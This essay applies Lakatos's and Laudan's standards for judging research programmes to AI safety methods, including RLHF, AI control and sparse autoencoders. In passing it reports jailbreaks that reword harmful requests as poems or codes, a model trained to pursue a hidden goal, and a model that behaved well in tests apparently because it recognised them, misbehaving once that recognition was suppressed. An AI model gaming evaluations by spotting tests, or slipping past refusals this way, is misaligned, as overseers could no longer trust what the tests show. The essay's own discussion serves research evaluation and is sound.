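Lakatos also distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 seconds of arc a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers knew this for decades and kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, even though it turned out to be wrong. He argued that all theories "are born refuted and die refuted" because each faces unexplained results from the start, so rejecting every refuted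 theory would leave none.

Popper was more careful than this rule suggests. He agreed that nobody can disprove a theory conclusively, and he once wrote that sticking to a theory for as long as possible has considerable value. Lakatos saw his own proposal as an improvement on this more careful view.

### Lakatos on what a programme keeps and what it changes

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn departed sharply from Popper by arguing that scientists spend most of their time inside a paradigm, a shared framework that gives them their problems and their standards for a good solution. When an experiment goes wrong, he argued, they usually doubt the experimenter before they doubt the framework. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* credits Kuhn with choosing a unit of analysis, the paradigm, that can survive small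 changes of theory, which lets us distinguish a revision from a wholesale rejection.

But Kuhn offered no exact rule for choosing between paradigms. According to Hempel's *Scientific Rationality*, Kuhn thought the search for such a rule was doomed and pointed instead to values that scientists share. Lakatos complained that this turned a change of paradigm into "a mystical conversion". He wanted to keep Kuhn's focus on units larger than a single theory and still have a standard for judging them.

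Lakatos judged research programmes, each of which is a series of theories with the same hard core. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) uses Newton's astronomy as its main example. Its hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A protective belt of other assumptions, such as the number of planets and their masses, surrounded the core. When a prediction failed, Newtonians changed the belt and left the core alone. Lakatos called the decision to spare the core the negative heuristic. The positive heuristic is a set of hints about how to change the belt. For Newtonians, one hint was to look for an unseen body whenever a planet strayed from its predicted path.

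When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 they found Neptune almost exactly there. When Mercury also strayed, they spent decades looking for a planet they called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Both times they protected the core of their programme, Newton's laws, by assuming there was an unseen planet, and nobody could have known beforehand which search would succeed.

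Lakatos judged a research programme by what its changes led to over time. It makes theoretical progress if each new version predicts something that neither the earlier versions nor any rival predicted. It makes empirical progress if some of those predictions come true. A programme is progressive if it does both, and degenerating otherwise. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after his death. Einstein's theory implied that stars near the Sun would seem to shift position during an eclipse, which nobody had thought to look for before.

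Lakatos's favourite example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialised society, and when it happened in Russia they explained it afterwards. Lakatos had been a Stalinist official in Hungary before he turned against communism, and he wanted a standard that would exclude Soviet Marxism from science. Anyone who designs a standard with a verdict in mind risks building that verdict into it. Researchers who judge rival safety methods can run the same risk, because they often have favourites too.

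Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating programme may recover, and one such recovery embarrassed his followers. In 1974 Peter Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos, judged that the attempt to explain differences between groups' average IQ scores by their environments was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that children and grandchildren were scoring much higher than their parents and grandparents had, which heredity couldn't explain. This put the environmental programme ahead. Lakatos never said how long a losing programme may go on, and his friend Paul Feyerabend argued that without a time limit Lakatos's standard rules nothing out.

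### What counts as a new success

Lakatos first counted a fact as novel only if nobody had known it beforehand. By this definition, Einstein's programme earned no credit when general relativity gave the right figure for Mercury's orbit, because physicists had known the figure for decades. Yet physicists saw this result as one of the theory's great successes.

Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that a well-known fact can still count as novel if no rival programme predicts it and nobody devised the new programme's hard core to explain it. For example, Einstein built general relativity to solve other problems, but it also gave the correct orbit for Mercury. Lakatos accepted this amendment.

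The amendment deals with a problem familiar in machine learning, where a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit any data it was trained on. Researchers therefore test the model on data they held back. Crupi (2023) draws this comparison in *The case of early Copernicanism*. If an astronomer had adjusted a theory until it matched Mercury's orbit, she would have learned very little from the match.

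Zahar's wording has a weakness, though, because it depends on what the theory's inventor was trying to do, and historians may never find that out. Crupi replaces the inventor's intentions with logic. In his version, an observed fact F strongly supports a theory T if

- T together with some other observed fact E implies F,
- T alone does not imply F, and
- E and F are logically independent of each other.

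The theory must therefore connect two facts that seemed unrelated. General relativity does this for Mercury's orbit, which follows from the theory together with other observations of the solar system. This counts even if Einstein had hoped all along to explain the orbit.

### What a fair judge could have said about Copernicus in 1600

In 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus published a system in which the Earth spun once a day and circled the Sun once a year. In Ptolemy's system, from the second century, the Earth stood still and each planet moved on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger one.

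Copernicus was right that the Earth moves, but his system didn't predict the planets' positions any better than Ptolemy's. Singham (2007), in *The Copernican myths*, quotes Kuhn's finding that both systems needed more than thirty circles and were about equally accurate. According to *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside*, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe found that his observations, the best of the century, fitted Copernicus's system worse than Ptolemy's in some places.

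The stars were a bigger problem. If the Earth moves round the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, an effect called parallax, but nobody could see it. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to show. At such distances, though, the stars would have to be enormous. Suppose a star looks one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) wide, and an astronomer's instruments would catch a yearly shift of that size. If he sees no shift, the Earth's whole orbit must look less than one minute wide from the star. The star looks a full minute wide from the Earth, so it must be bigger than the orbit. Tycho did this kind of calculation with his own measurements and called such stars absurd.

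The physics of the time also counted against Copernicus. Nobody could explain what would push something as heavy as the Earth through space, or why a stone dropped from a tower on a spinning Earth should land at the foot of the tower instead of some way off. Singham, following Kuhn, points out that anyone who accepted Copernicus had to reopen a whole class of problems that physicists thought they had solved.

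In 1588 Tycho proposed a system in which the planets circled the Sun, while the Sun and Moon circled a motionless Earth. It gave the planets exactly the same apparent motions as Copernicus's system, but it allowed the stars to be close by and of reasonable size. Danielson and Graney conclude that Tycho's system fitted the available data better, and this advantage came entirely from the stars and the physics. They estimate that no more than a dozen serious astronomers had accepted a moving Earth by 1600.

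Some Copernicans defended their theory badly. Christoph Rothmann wrote to Tycho that enormous stars were no problem, since an infinite God could make them as large as he liked. That is a typical degenerating move, because it explains away any size of star and predicts nothing. But the assumption Rothmann was defending, that the stars are extremely far away, was true. Copernicans protected their core with it for 295 years before anyone could confirm it. Friedrich Bessel measured a star's parallax in 1838, and at about the same time George Airy explained that stars look wider than they are because of the way light waves pass through an eye or a telescope.

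Copernicus did have a better explanation of how the planets seem to move. Mars usually drifts one way against the stars, but every couple of years it goes backwards for a while, always when it is opposite the Sun in the sky. In Copernicus's system this has to happen, because that is when the faster Earth overtakes Mars on the inside. Ptolemy's followers could reproduce the pattern, but only by timing Mars's epicycle to match the Sun, which nothing in their basic theory required. Crupi lists nine facts of this sort and argues that, by his criterion, all of them strongly support Copernicus.

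Historians and philosophers still disagree about how much that was worth. Crupi calls the most common view "epistemic luck", meaning that the early Copernicans were right without good reasons. He finds versions of it in Duhem, Kuhn and Graney. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought Tycho's system was clearly the best available until Newton. Lakatos and Zahar disagreed, and so did the historian N. M. Swerdlow, who wrote that Copernicus "had very good reasons and quite a lot of them". In 1992 Neil Thomason objected that Copernicus had set out to explain the planets' backward motion, so by Zahar's test he deserved little credit for explaining it. Crupi developed his logical version partly to meet this objection.

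Crupi's argument is stronger against Ptolemy than against Tycho. He treats Tycho's system as a minor variant of Ptolemy's with the same core, from which the nine facts don't follow. But if "the planets circle the Sun" belongs to Tycho's core, Mars must move backwards when it is opposite the Sun in his system too, and the facts no longer favour Copernicus over him. The verdict depends on how the judge separates the core from the protective belt, and Lakatos gave no procedure for doing that.

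Crupi himself raises another difficulty. Aristarchus proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC, when Greek astronomers already knew these facts, but it won few followers. If the evidence was so strong, it should have impressed those astronomers. Crupi's preferred answer is that it did, and that the writings that would prove it are lost. He admits that this is far from the mainstream view.

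A fair judge in 1600 should have declined to accept Copernicus's system, since Tycho's did as well on the planets and better on nearly everything else. But the judge could still have told a young astronomer that Copernicus's system was well worth working on, because it tied together facts that Ptolemy had to build in separately, and its supporters could say what to look for with better instruments. The judge could also have used it straight away for practical purposes, as many astronomers did, adopting Copernicus's tables and methods while regarding the moving Earth as a convenient fiction.

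Johannes Kepler was one of the few who pursued the idea. He used Tycho's observations of Mars to work out that planets move in ellipses, and his tables of 1627 were far more accurate than earlier ones. Newton supplied the missing physics sixty years later. Most astronomers accepted the idea because of what Kepler and Newton had achieved with it, long before anyone observed parallax. Kepler could not have achieved much with it without the data from Tycho, who thought the idea was wrong.

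### Laudan's alternative of judging by speed

The American philosopher Larry Laudan thought that Lakatos paid too much attention to novel predictions. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he proposed to judge a research tradition, his name for something like a programme, by how well its theories solve problems. His measure was roughly

effectiveness = importance of the problems solved − importance of the anomalies and conceptual problems created

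Anomalies are observations that a theory should explain but doesn't. A conceptual problem might be a contradiction within the theory or a clash with another theory that scientists have good reason to believe. Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves created several such clashes.

Laudan then distinguished accepting a tradition from pursuing it. Scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most problems, but they may reasonably pursue the one that is improving fastest, even if it is still far behind. Suppose an established tradition has a score of 40 and gained 2 points last year, while its rival has a score of 9 and gained 5. On Laudan's view, a scientist should still accept the established tradition, but she could reasonably spend her career on the rival.

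This gives a funder a clear reason to support a method that loses every comparison today. It also has an advantage over Lakatos's standard, because solving a well-known problem counts in a method's favour even without a new prediction.

*In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1978) pointed out early on that Laudan needs to count solved problems and weigh them against each other. It is far from obvious how to do that. "Models obey instructions hidden in web pages" might be one problem, or fifty if each kind of web page counts separately. In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, von Eckardt (1990) criticised Laudan's rule about speed with cognitive science in mind, a young field that people then disagreed was worth working on.

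Speed can mislead, because new traditions often start with the easiest problems, so a fast first year may not last. The comparison also depends on whether speed is measured in total or per researcher. If 200 researchers solve ten problems a year with the established method and five researchers solve two with its rival, the established method is five times as fast in total, but the rival is eight times as fast per researcher. A funder deciding where to put the next researcher should care more about the second figure, though it is an average, and a sixth researcher may add less than the first five did on average.

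Laudan's rule identifies traditions that are reasonable to pursue, but it doesn't forbid pursuing others. That matters for the newest ideas, which have no rate of progress because nobody has worked on them yet. In 1600 the Copernican tradition had not been solving problems especially quickly. It began solving them faster only after Kepler had decided to work on it.

### Applying these standards to safety methods

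A safety programme also has a hard core, though its supporters rarely write it down. The table gives one plausible way to separate the hard core from the rest for three safety programmes.

| Programme | Hard core | What supporters can change after a failure | What would count as a novel success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Training a model towards answers people prefer makes it behave safely | The reward model, the penalty β, who or what compares the answers | Good behaviour in a kind of situation that the comparisons never covered |
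| AI control | Developers can get useful work safely out of a model they don't trust | The monitors, the limits on access, how much people check | Safeguards stop a form of sabotage that their designers had not thought of |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A proof about a mathematical model of the world can establish that a system is safe | The model, the specification, the kind of system | The verifier catches a dangerous plan that passed every ordinary test |

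DPO and constitutional AI don't need separate rows. Both change RLHF's protective belt but keep its core, the idea that human preferences are a good guide to safety. If DPO outperformed RLHF, that would not be evidence against this idea.

Suppose a team trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker gets round it by writing the request as a poem. The team adds poems to the training data, which stops that attack, but the next attacker succeeds by using a foreign language. The team fixes that too, and another attacker succeeds with a code. By Lakatos's standard this programme is degenerating, because its supporters are always responding to the last failure.

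Suppose a second team sees the poem and decides that the model has learned to react to a request's wording instead of its purpose. The team changes the training to fix that, without adding poems, and predicts that the new model will also refuse harmful requests written in foreign languages or in codes. If it does, the team has made progress in Lakatos's sense, even if its model still refuses fewer harmful requests overall than the first team's.

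A success is therefore the strongest evidence for a method's core idea when it comes on a task that the method was not built or tuned for and where the incumbent fails. Supporters should also be able to explain why the core idea led them to expect it. In Crupi's conditions, as applied here, E is the set of results the researchers used to adjust the method, and F is a different result. F supports the core idea only if that idea is needed to infer F from E. If anyone could have guessed F from E, for instance because the "new" test is a reworded copy of the old one, the method deserves little credit.

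Neuroscientists have already tried judging a research programme this way. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) defends the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Critics had pointed out that tiny changes to a picture fool these networks but not people, and concluded that the networks were the wrong model. Doerig and colleagues reply that the failure should lead researchers to look for whatever makes human vision robust, which the networks lack.

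That is a reasonable use of Lakatos, but it also shows how easily a programme's supporters can protect it. The core here is the claim that neural networks are a good language for stating theories about the brain, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that would count against a language. Doerig and colleagues also work in the field they judge to be "highly progressive". They may well be right, but a verdict from a rival, or from a sceptic who had agreed to the criteria beforehand, would be more convincing.

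Supporters of a safety method are also tempted to redefine its core claim after every failure. To prevent this, they should write the claim down before the results come in. It should be specific enough that evidence could refute it, but broad enough that one bad result wouldn't end the programme. "Human feedback can help to make AI safer" is too broad, and "this reward model prevents deception" is too narrow.

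### Whether a line of work leads to better ones

Most of the details of Copernicus's system were wrong, and its value lay in the work it led to. He still described the planets' motions with circles, and one of his early manuscripts counts 34 of them. The historian Otto Neugebauer thought that without Tycho and Kepler, the system would only have prolonged Ptolemy's in a slightly more complicated form.

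Some AI safety researchers apply a similar test to their own field. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests asking whether a line of research will lead to better ones, as well as whether people can make progress on it now. The post describes a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth about natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts. Wentworth guessed that the right paradigm for alignment was perhaps three paradigms away from his own, and that his work was likely to produce one closer to it.

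The post contrasts this with AI control, which it associates with Ryan Greenblatt. It describes control as useful for systems that might arrive soon, but says critics doubt that it will lead to anything deeper. The post presents its account of the dispute as a hazy recollection. Greenblatt replied that he didn't remember the exchange but that it sounded plausible. He described the aim as getting "a huge amount of useful work out of AIs", work that might then help align far more capable ones. If that happened, control would lead to better methods after all, because the AI systems it kept in check would help invent them.

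This criterion is easy to abuse because nobody can observe today what a method will lead to. A researcher with no results can always say that they will come two paradigms later. The criterion is more useful for judging earlier work, because people can ask whether researchers outside the original group have built on it and whether its failures taught them something they could use. One reply to the post suggests also asking whether the work's value depends on its assumptions being right, or whether researchers would also gain a lot from finding out where those assumptions are wrong.

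Lakatos called the opposite a degenerating problem-shift, in which people end up solving only problems that they created themselves. His example was the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had set out to show how evidence can partly confirm scientific theories. Each problem Carnap solved raised smaller ones, and in Lakatos's view he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The example is contentious, because most philosophers at the time thought that Carnap had won his argument with Popper. But a safety team should still worry if it set out to prevent deception and now spends its time improving scores on a benchmark that only its own members use.

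### The objection that safety research is engineering

Physicists want a true theory, whereas AI safety researchers want a machine that behaves well, so someone could fairly say that standards made for theories don't apply to machines. People will cross a bridge, for example, even if its design led to no novel predictions.

The objection is partly right. It applies less to Laudan's standard, which was always about solving problems, than to Lakatos's, which can undervalue useful work. For example, DPO makes training simpler, which is valuable even if DPO predicts nothing surprising. A developer who wants to rely on a method should prefer a dull but reliable one to a brilliant one that is less reliable.

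Rival designs can coexist more easily than rival theories. *Paradigms and Theory Choice in AI* points out that car engineers and locomotive engineers draw on similar science but build different things. Two theories that disagree about whether the Earth moves can't both be right, but a developer can train a model with RLHF and also monitor it with AI control. A rival safety method may therefore be worth using because it catches failures that the established pipeline misses, even if it never beats that pipeline overall.

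Engineers can test a bridge by loading it with more weight than it will ever carry, but safety researchers can't yet test a method on systems far more capable than today's, where they most need it to work. The claim that a method will still work on the next generation of models is therefore a prediction, and people need some way to judge it before those models arrive. A record of success on tasks the method was not built for is better evidence for that prediction than a high score on familiar ones, as KTO's poor results on unfamiliar prompts suggest.

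It is hard to say how much better a progressive programme's prospects are. Lakatos told Popper that Popper's rules needed a "whiff of 'inductivism'", some principle linking success in tests to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos's own standard needs such a principle too. In AI safety, the principle would be that methods which succeed in surprising ways on present models tend to keep working on future ones. That is plausible while future models resemble present ones, but doubtful if developers switch to a very different design. *Conceptual issues in AI safety* makes the related argument that bets on present-day safety work should depend on how long people expect the current AI paradigm to last. Even a progressive programme could become irrelevant if that paradigm is replaced.

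### The objection that the field is too young

People often call AI alignment "pre-paradigmatic", a term from Kuhn for a field that has no shared framework yet. If researchers don't agree on which problems matter or what would solve them, there may be no programmes to compare, and Lakatos's vocabulary would make early guesses look more orderly than they are.

Kuhn's picture makes this objection look too strong. Kuhn thought that a mature science normally has one dominant paradigm, but Lakatos replied that competing programmes are normal, so disagreement alone doesn't make a field too young to judge. Safety researchers also agree on their goals more than scientists in a new field usually do. Supporters of RLHF and of guaranteed safe AI both want systems that don't deceive or harm people. They can agree that a model that lies about its work has failed, even though they would fix it in different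 ways. *Conversation about paradigms* suggests that the field should aim to be able to create a paradigm, find its faults and replace it, rather than to settle on a single one.

A method's youth does make it harder to judge, because Lakatos assessed a series of versions and Laudan assessed a rate of progress, and both require at least two points in time. Researchers have revised RLHF repeatedly, so anyone can ask what each revision achieved that the one before could not. Guaranteed safe AI was proposed only in 2024, so its record is short. A method published last month has only one version, so it would be a mistake to call it progressive or degenerating.

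A funder has to judge a method that new by other things, such as how valuable it would be if it worked and how cheaply it could be tested. The funder can also make the later judgement easier by asking the method's supporters to write down at the start which idea they won't give up, which parts they expect to change, and what result in the next round would surprise users of the established method.

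## Sparse autoencoders, which lost to simpler methods

In 2025, AI safety researchers had to make this kind of judgement about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are used to find out which concepts a language model is using. SAEs are a tool from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers had been applying them to language models only since 2023, but had already published at least eight versions, so there was a record to judge. Some of the people who tested SAEs had helped develop them and hoped they would beat simpler methods.

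### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model used in all three main 2025 tests, the list has 3,584 numbers. Few of them correspond to anything recognisable on their own. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model seems to represent more concepts than the list has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts.

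An SAE is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Its supporters hope that each entry will stand for one concept. In the simplest version, which *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) writes out, an encoder computes the longer list f from the activations h, and a decoder uses f to rebuild an approximation ĥ:

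f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are grids of adjustable numbers, b₁ and b₂ are adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the space of activations, so the decoder describes h as a sum of directions, each multiplied by one entry of f. Developers train the SAE to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the entries of f and multiplies the total by λ, which sets how heavily training penalises a list with many active entries. If λ is 0.1, an entry with the value 2 adds 0.2 to the penalty. Training would keep that entry if it reduced the error by 0.5, but would push it towards zero if it reduced the error by only 0.1. Developers also fix the length of each column of W₂, because otherwise training could make the penalty almost vanish by shrinking the entries and lengthening the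 columns.

Researchers don't have to specify in advance which concepts to look for. They name the entries, or latents, afterwards, usually by showing a language model the passages in which a latent is most active and asking what the passages have in common. One of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B has about 131,000 latents, of which about 114 are active at a time.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers couldn't check the latents against one. They mostly measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations at a given level of sparsity, and newer SAEs kept improving on this proxy. In 2025 several teams instead tested whether SAEs helped with tasks people already wanted done.

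### The linear probe

The method to beat was the linear probe. To build one that detects, say, requests for help with a crime, researchers collect prompts that do and don't contain such a request and record the model's activations on each. They then fit one weight for each activation, so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Here σ is the same function that turns reward differences into probabilities in RLHF. Training adjusts w and b to minimise −log p on the positive examples and −log(1 − p) on the negative ones. A simpler alternative, difference in means, doesn't need even that. It subtracts the average activations on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones and uses the result as w.

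A probe takes little compute to train, but it needs labelled examples and finds only the concept those examples define. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute but produces thousands of candidate concepts at once. Researchers can also combine the two by training a probe on a few of the SAE's latents instead of the raw activations. They expected this SAE probe to be more robust, because an ordinary probe can use any accidental pattern among thousands of activation values, whereas a few meaningful latents should contain mostly the concept.

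### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested that expectation in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt, including when the user disguises it with a jailbreak. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals.

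The team scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to do better.

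The team then trained the SAEs further on chat conversations to give them a better chance, but this closed only about half of the gap. It also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of on h. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored lower than those trained on h, by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the one trained further, so the SAEs were discarding information that mattered for the task.

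A baseline that scores 0.999 leaves almost no room for improvement, so this test could reveal a weakness in SAEs but hardly a strength. The team had reason to expect a harder test, since it thought the ordinary probe would do poorly on new jailbreaks. It also admits that SAEs helped the ordinary probe. By inspecting the SAE latents, the team found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and it removed this accidental clue before training either kind of probe.

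### Over a hundred other detection tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, testing SAE probes against five standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging grammar. They also made the tasks harder in ways they thought might favour SAEs, by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer rare, mislabelling some examples or changing the kind of text.

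To avoid rewarding a lucky pick among many SAEs, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method for each task by its performance on separate validation data, and measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the final result. With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and results were slightly worse on average than without them. Adding SAE probes also brought no average improvement when data was scarce or some answers were rare. Validation data would have been misleading for the tests with mislabelled data and changed text, so the researchers compared single methods directly, and ordinary probes again did better overall.

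A well-named latent can still fail when the prompts change language. A latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English, but its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, because it responded to the English words rather than the idea.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues worked out how a weak baseline could produce one. The Anthropic probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni's team had used only the last token. Switching to the highest value raised the share of tasks that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But an ordinary probe can also use the whole prompt if it learns which tokens to focus on. Against that baseline, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*,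 members of the team write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

The study also compared eight versions of the SAE from 2023 and 2024. Newer versions did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. So for over a year, developers had been improving the proxy measure without clearly improving what it was meant to stand for.

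### Steering a model towards a concept

Researchers also use a concept's direction to steer a model, by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts. The concepts came from the published names of SAE latents, so each had a latent that supposedly matched it. A language model judged whether the steered answers included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, which gave a combined score from 0 to 2.

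| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from badly named latents. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent, the SAEs' average score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is respectable but only about as good as counting words, and anyone who has labelled examples could train a probe instead. In steering, SAEs beat the linear probe but did worse than difference in means, and choosing latents better did not close the gap. Telling the model in the prompt to mention the concept worked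 best.

SAEs didn't lose for lack of research effort, since difference in means takes only one subtraction. The two detection studies were not entirely independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, but both researchers leaned towards wanting SAEs to succeed. Wu and colleagues had an incentive to find that SAEs did poorly, because they were also proposing their own steering method. But simple baselines also beat SAEs in their study, and their detection results agreed with those of the other two teams.

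Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to give SAE research a lower priority because of several failures, including other researchers' failed attempts to remove knowledge from a model with SAEs. The team said its own result alone would not have been enough. It also said it couldn't tell whether SAEs had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent, which better training might fix, or whether harmful intent isn't a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might lose.

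### The defence that SAEs are for discovery

In *Position* (2025), first titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues responded to the negative results. They point out that in the failed tests, researchers knew the concept in advance and wanted to detect it or steer with it. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts researchers don't already know. For example, an auditor might want to know which unsuspected features of a loan application influence a model's decision, but can't collect labelled examples of something nobody has thought of.

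SAEs have had successes of this kind. Researchers studying why models invent facts unexpectedly found latents that seemed to activate when a model recognised a person or thing. Steering with those latents made the model invent answers it would otherwise have declined to give, or decline questions it could have answered. In another exercise, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal used SAEs among other tools to uncover it. Google DeepMind's team, despite its disappointment, still considers SAEs powerful for discovery.

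By Lakatos's standards, the defence is partly a retreat. Supporters had hoped that SAEs would make a model's activations readable for nearly any purpose, and the defence claims less than that. The researchers who ran the detection tests had also predicted that SAE probes would cope better with unfamiliar data, and that prediction failed. Peng and colleagues sorted the successes from the failures after both were known, when a dividing line is easy to draw. But SAEs were meant from the start to find concepts without labels, and several of Peng's team had published a way of generating hypotheses with SAEs four months before the defence. So they didn't invent discovery as a purpose to escape the bad results.

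The narrower claim would make the programme progressive if SAEs uncovered things that other methods missed. There is little evidence that they do. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE latent to discover that, in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, ChatGPT's texts tended to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, found that it responded most to punctuation, and concluded that the probe could have led them to the same discovery. But by then they already knew what they were looking for, which makes any method seem better at discovery than it is. A fairer test would give two equally skilled teams the same model with a hidden flaw, let only one team use SAEs, and compare what they found.

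### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

In late 2025 the same Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favor of problems it could make measurable progress on now. Nanda, who leads the team, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field he had once dreamed of was probably dead.

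The team regrets how it spent 2024. It had measured its SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It now wants every project to have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a goal involving future models. It wants researchers to try the simplest methods on that task first and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail.

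Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed a direction for "this is a test" and subtracted it from the model's activations, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The work didn't require understanding the whole model, and without it Anthropic might have trusted a misleading score.

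Many researchers already work this way. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people do so full time. But some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* feared that it would steer people away from important discoveries. One commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have named the practical benefits of their theories in advance. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Both can be right about history, in which case they disagree about how much of the field should look for the rare large discovery.

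### Weight-sparse transformers, a rival that gives up capability

Meanwhile, OpenAI's interpretability researchers were trying another way to fully understand models. An SAE tries to untangle an ordinary model after training, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models that were less tangled to begin with. A model's weights are the adjustable numbers that connect its parts, and in the sparsest of these models only about one weight in a thousand was not zero. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each grid and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on.

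The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of parts and connections that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task.

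The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another neuron's value is positive for one kind of mark and negative for the other. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model uses that value to choose the matching mark.

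A second circuit led to a surprising prediction that proved correct, which is a novel success in Lakatos's sense. To close a nested list, the model must track how many brackets are open. The researchers found that it detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. If so, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Long lists caused this error in the model and also in ordinary models of similar ability, which the researchers had not analysed.

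Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run and will probably never match the best models. Larger sparse models are more capable and easier to read, but the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond some tens of millions of nonzero weights. They had explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one, layer by layer, so that people could understand the ordinary model by reading the sparse one. The results were preliminary, and the connections are a form of SAE, so some of the difficulties with SAEs may return.

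### Whether full understanding is still worth pursuing

Leo Gao, the first author of that work, had also led a 2024 study on building larger SAEs. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal statement from late 2025, he argues that the ambitious programme is not dead. He kept its central idea, that people can understand a network by breaking it into sparse parts, but changed where the sparsity comes from. In Lakatos's terms, this is a change to the protective belt.

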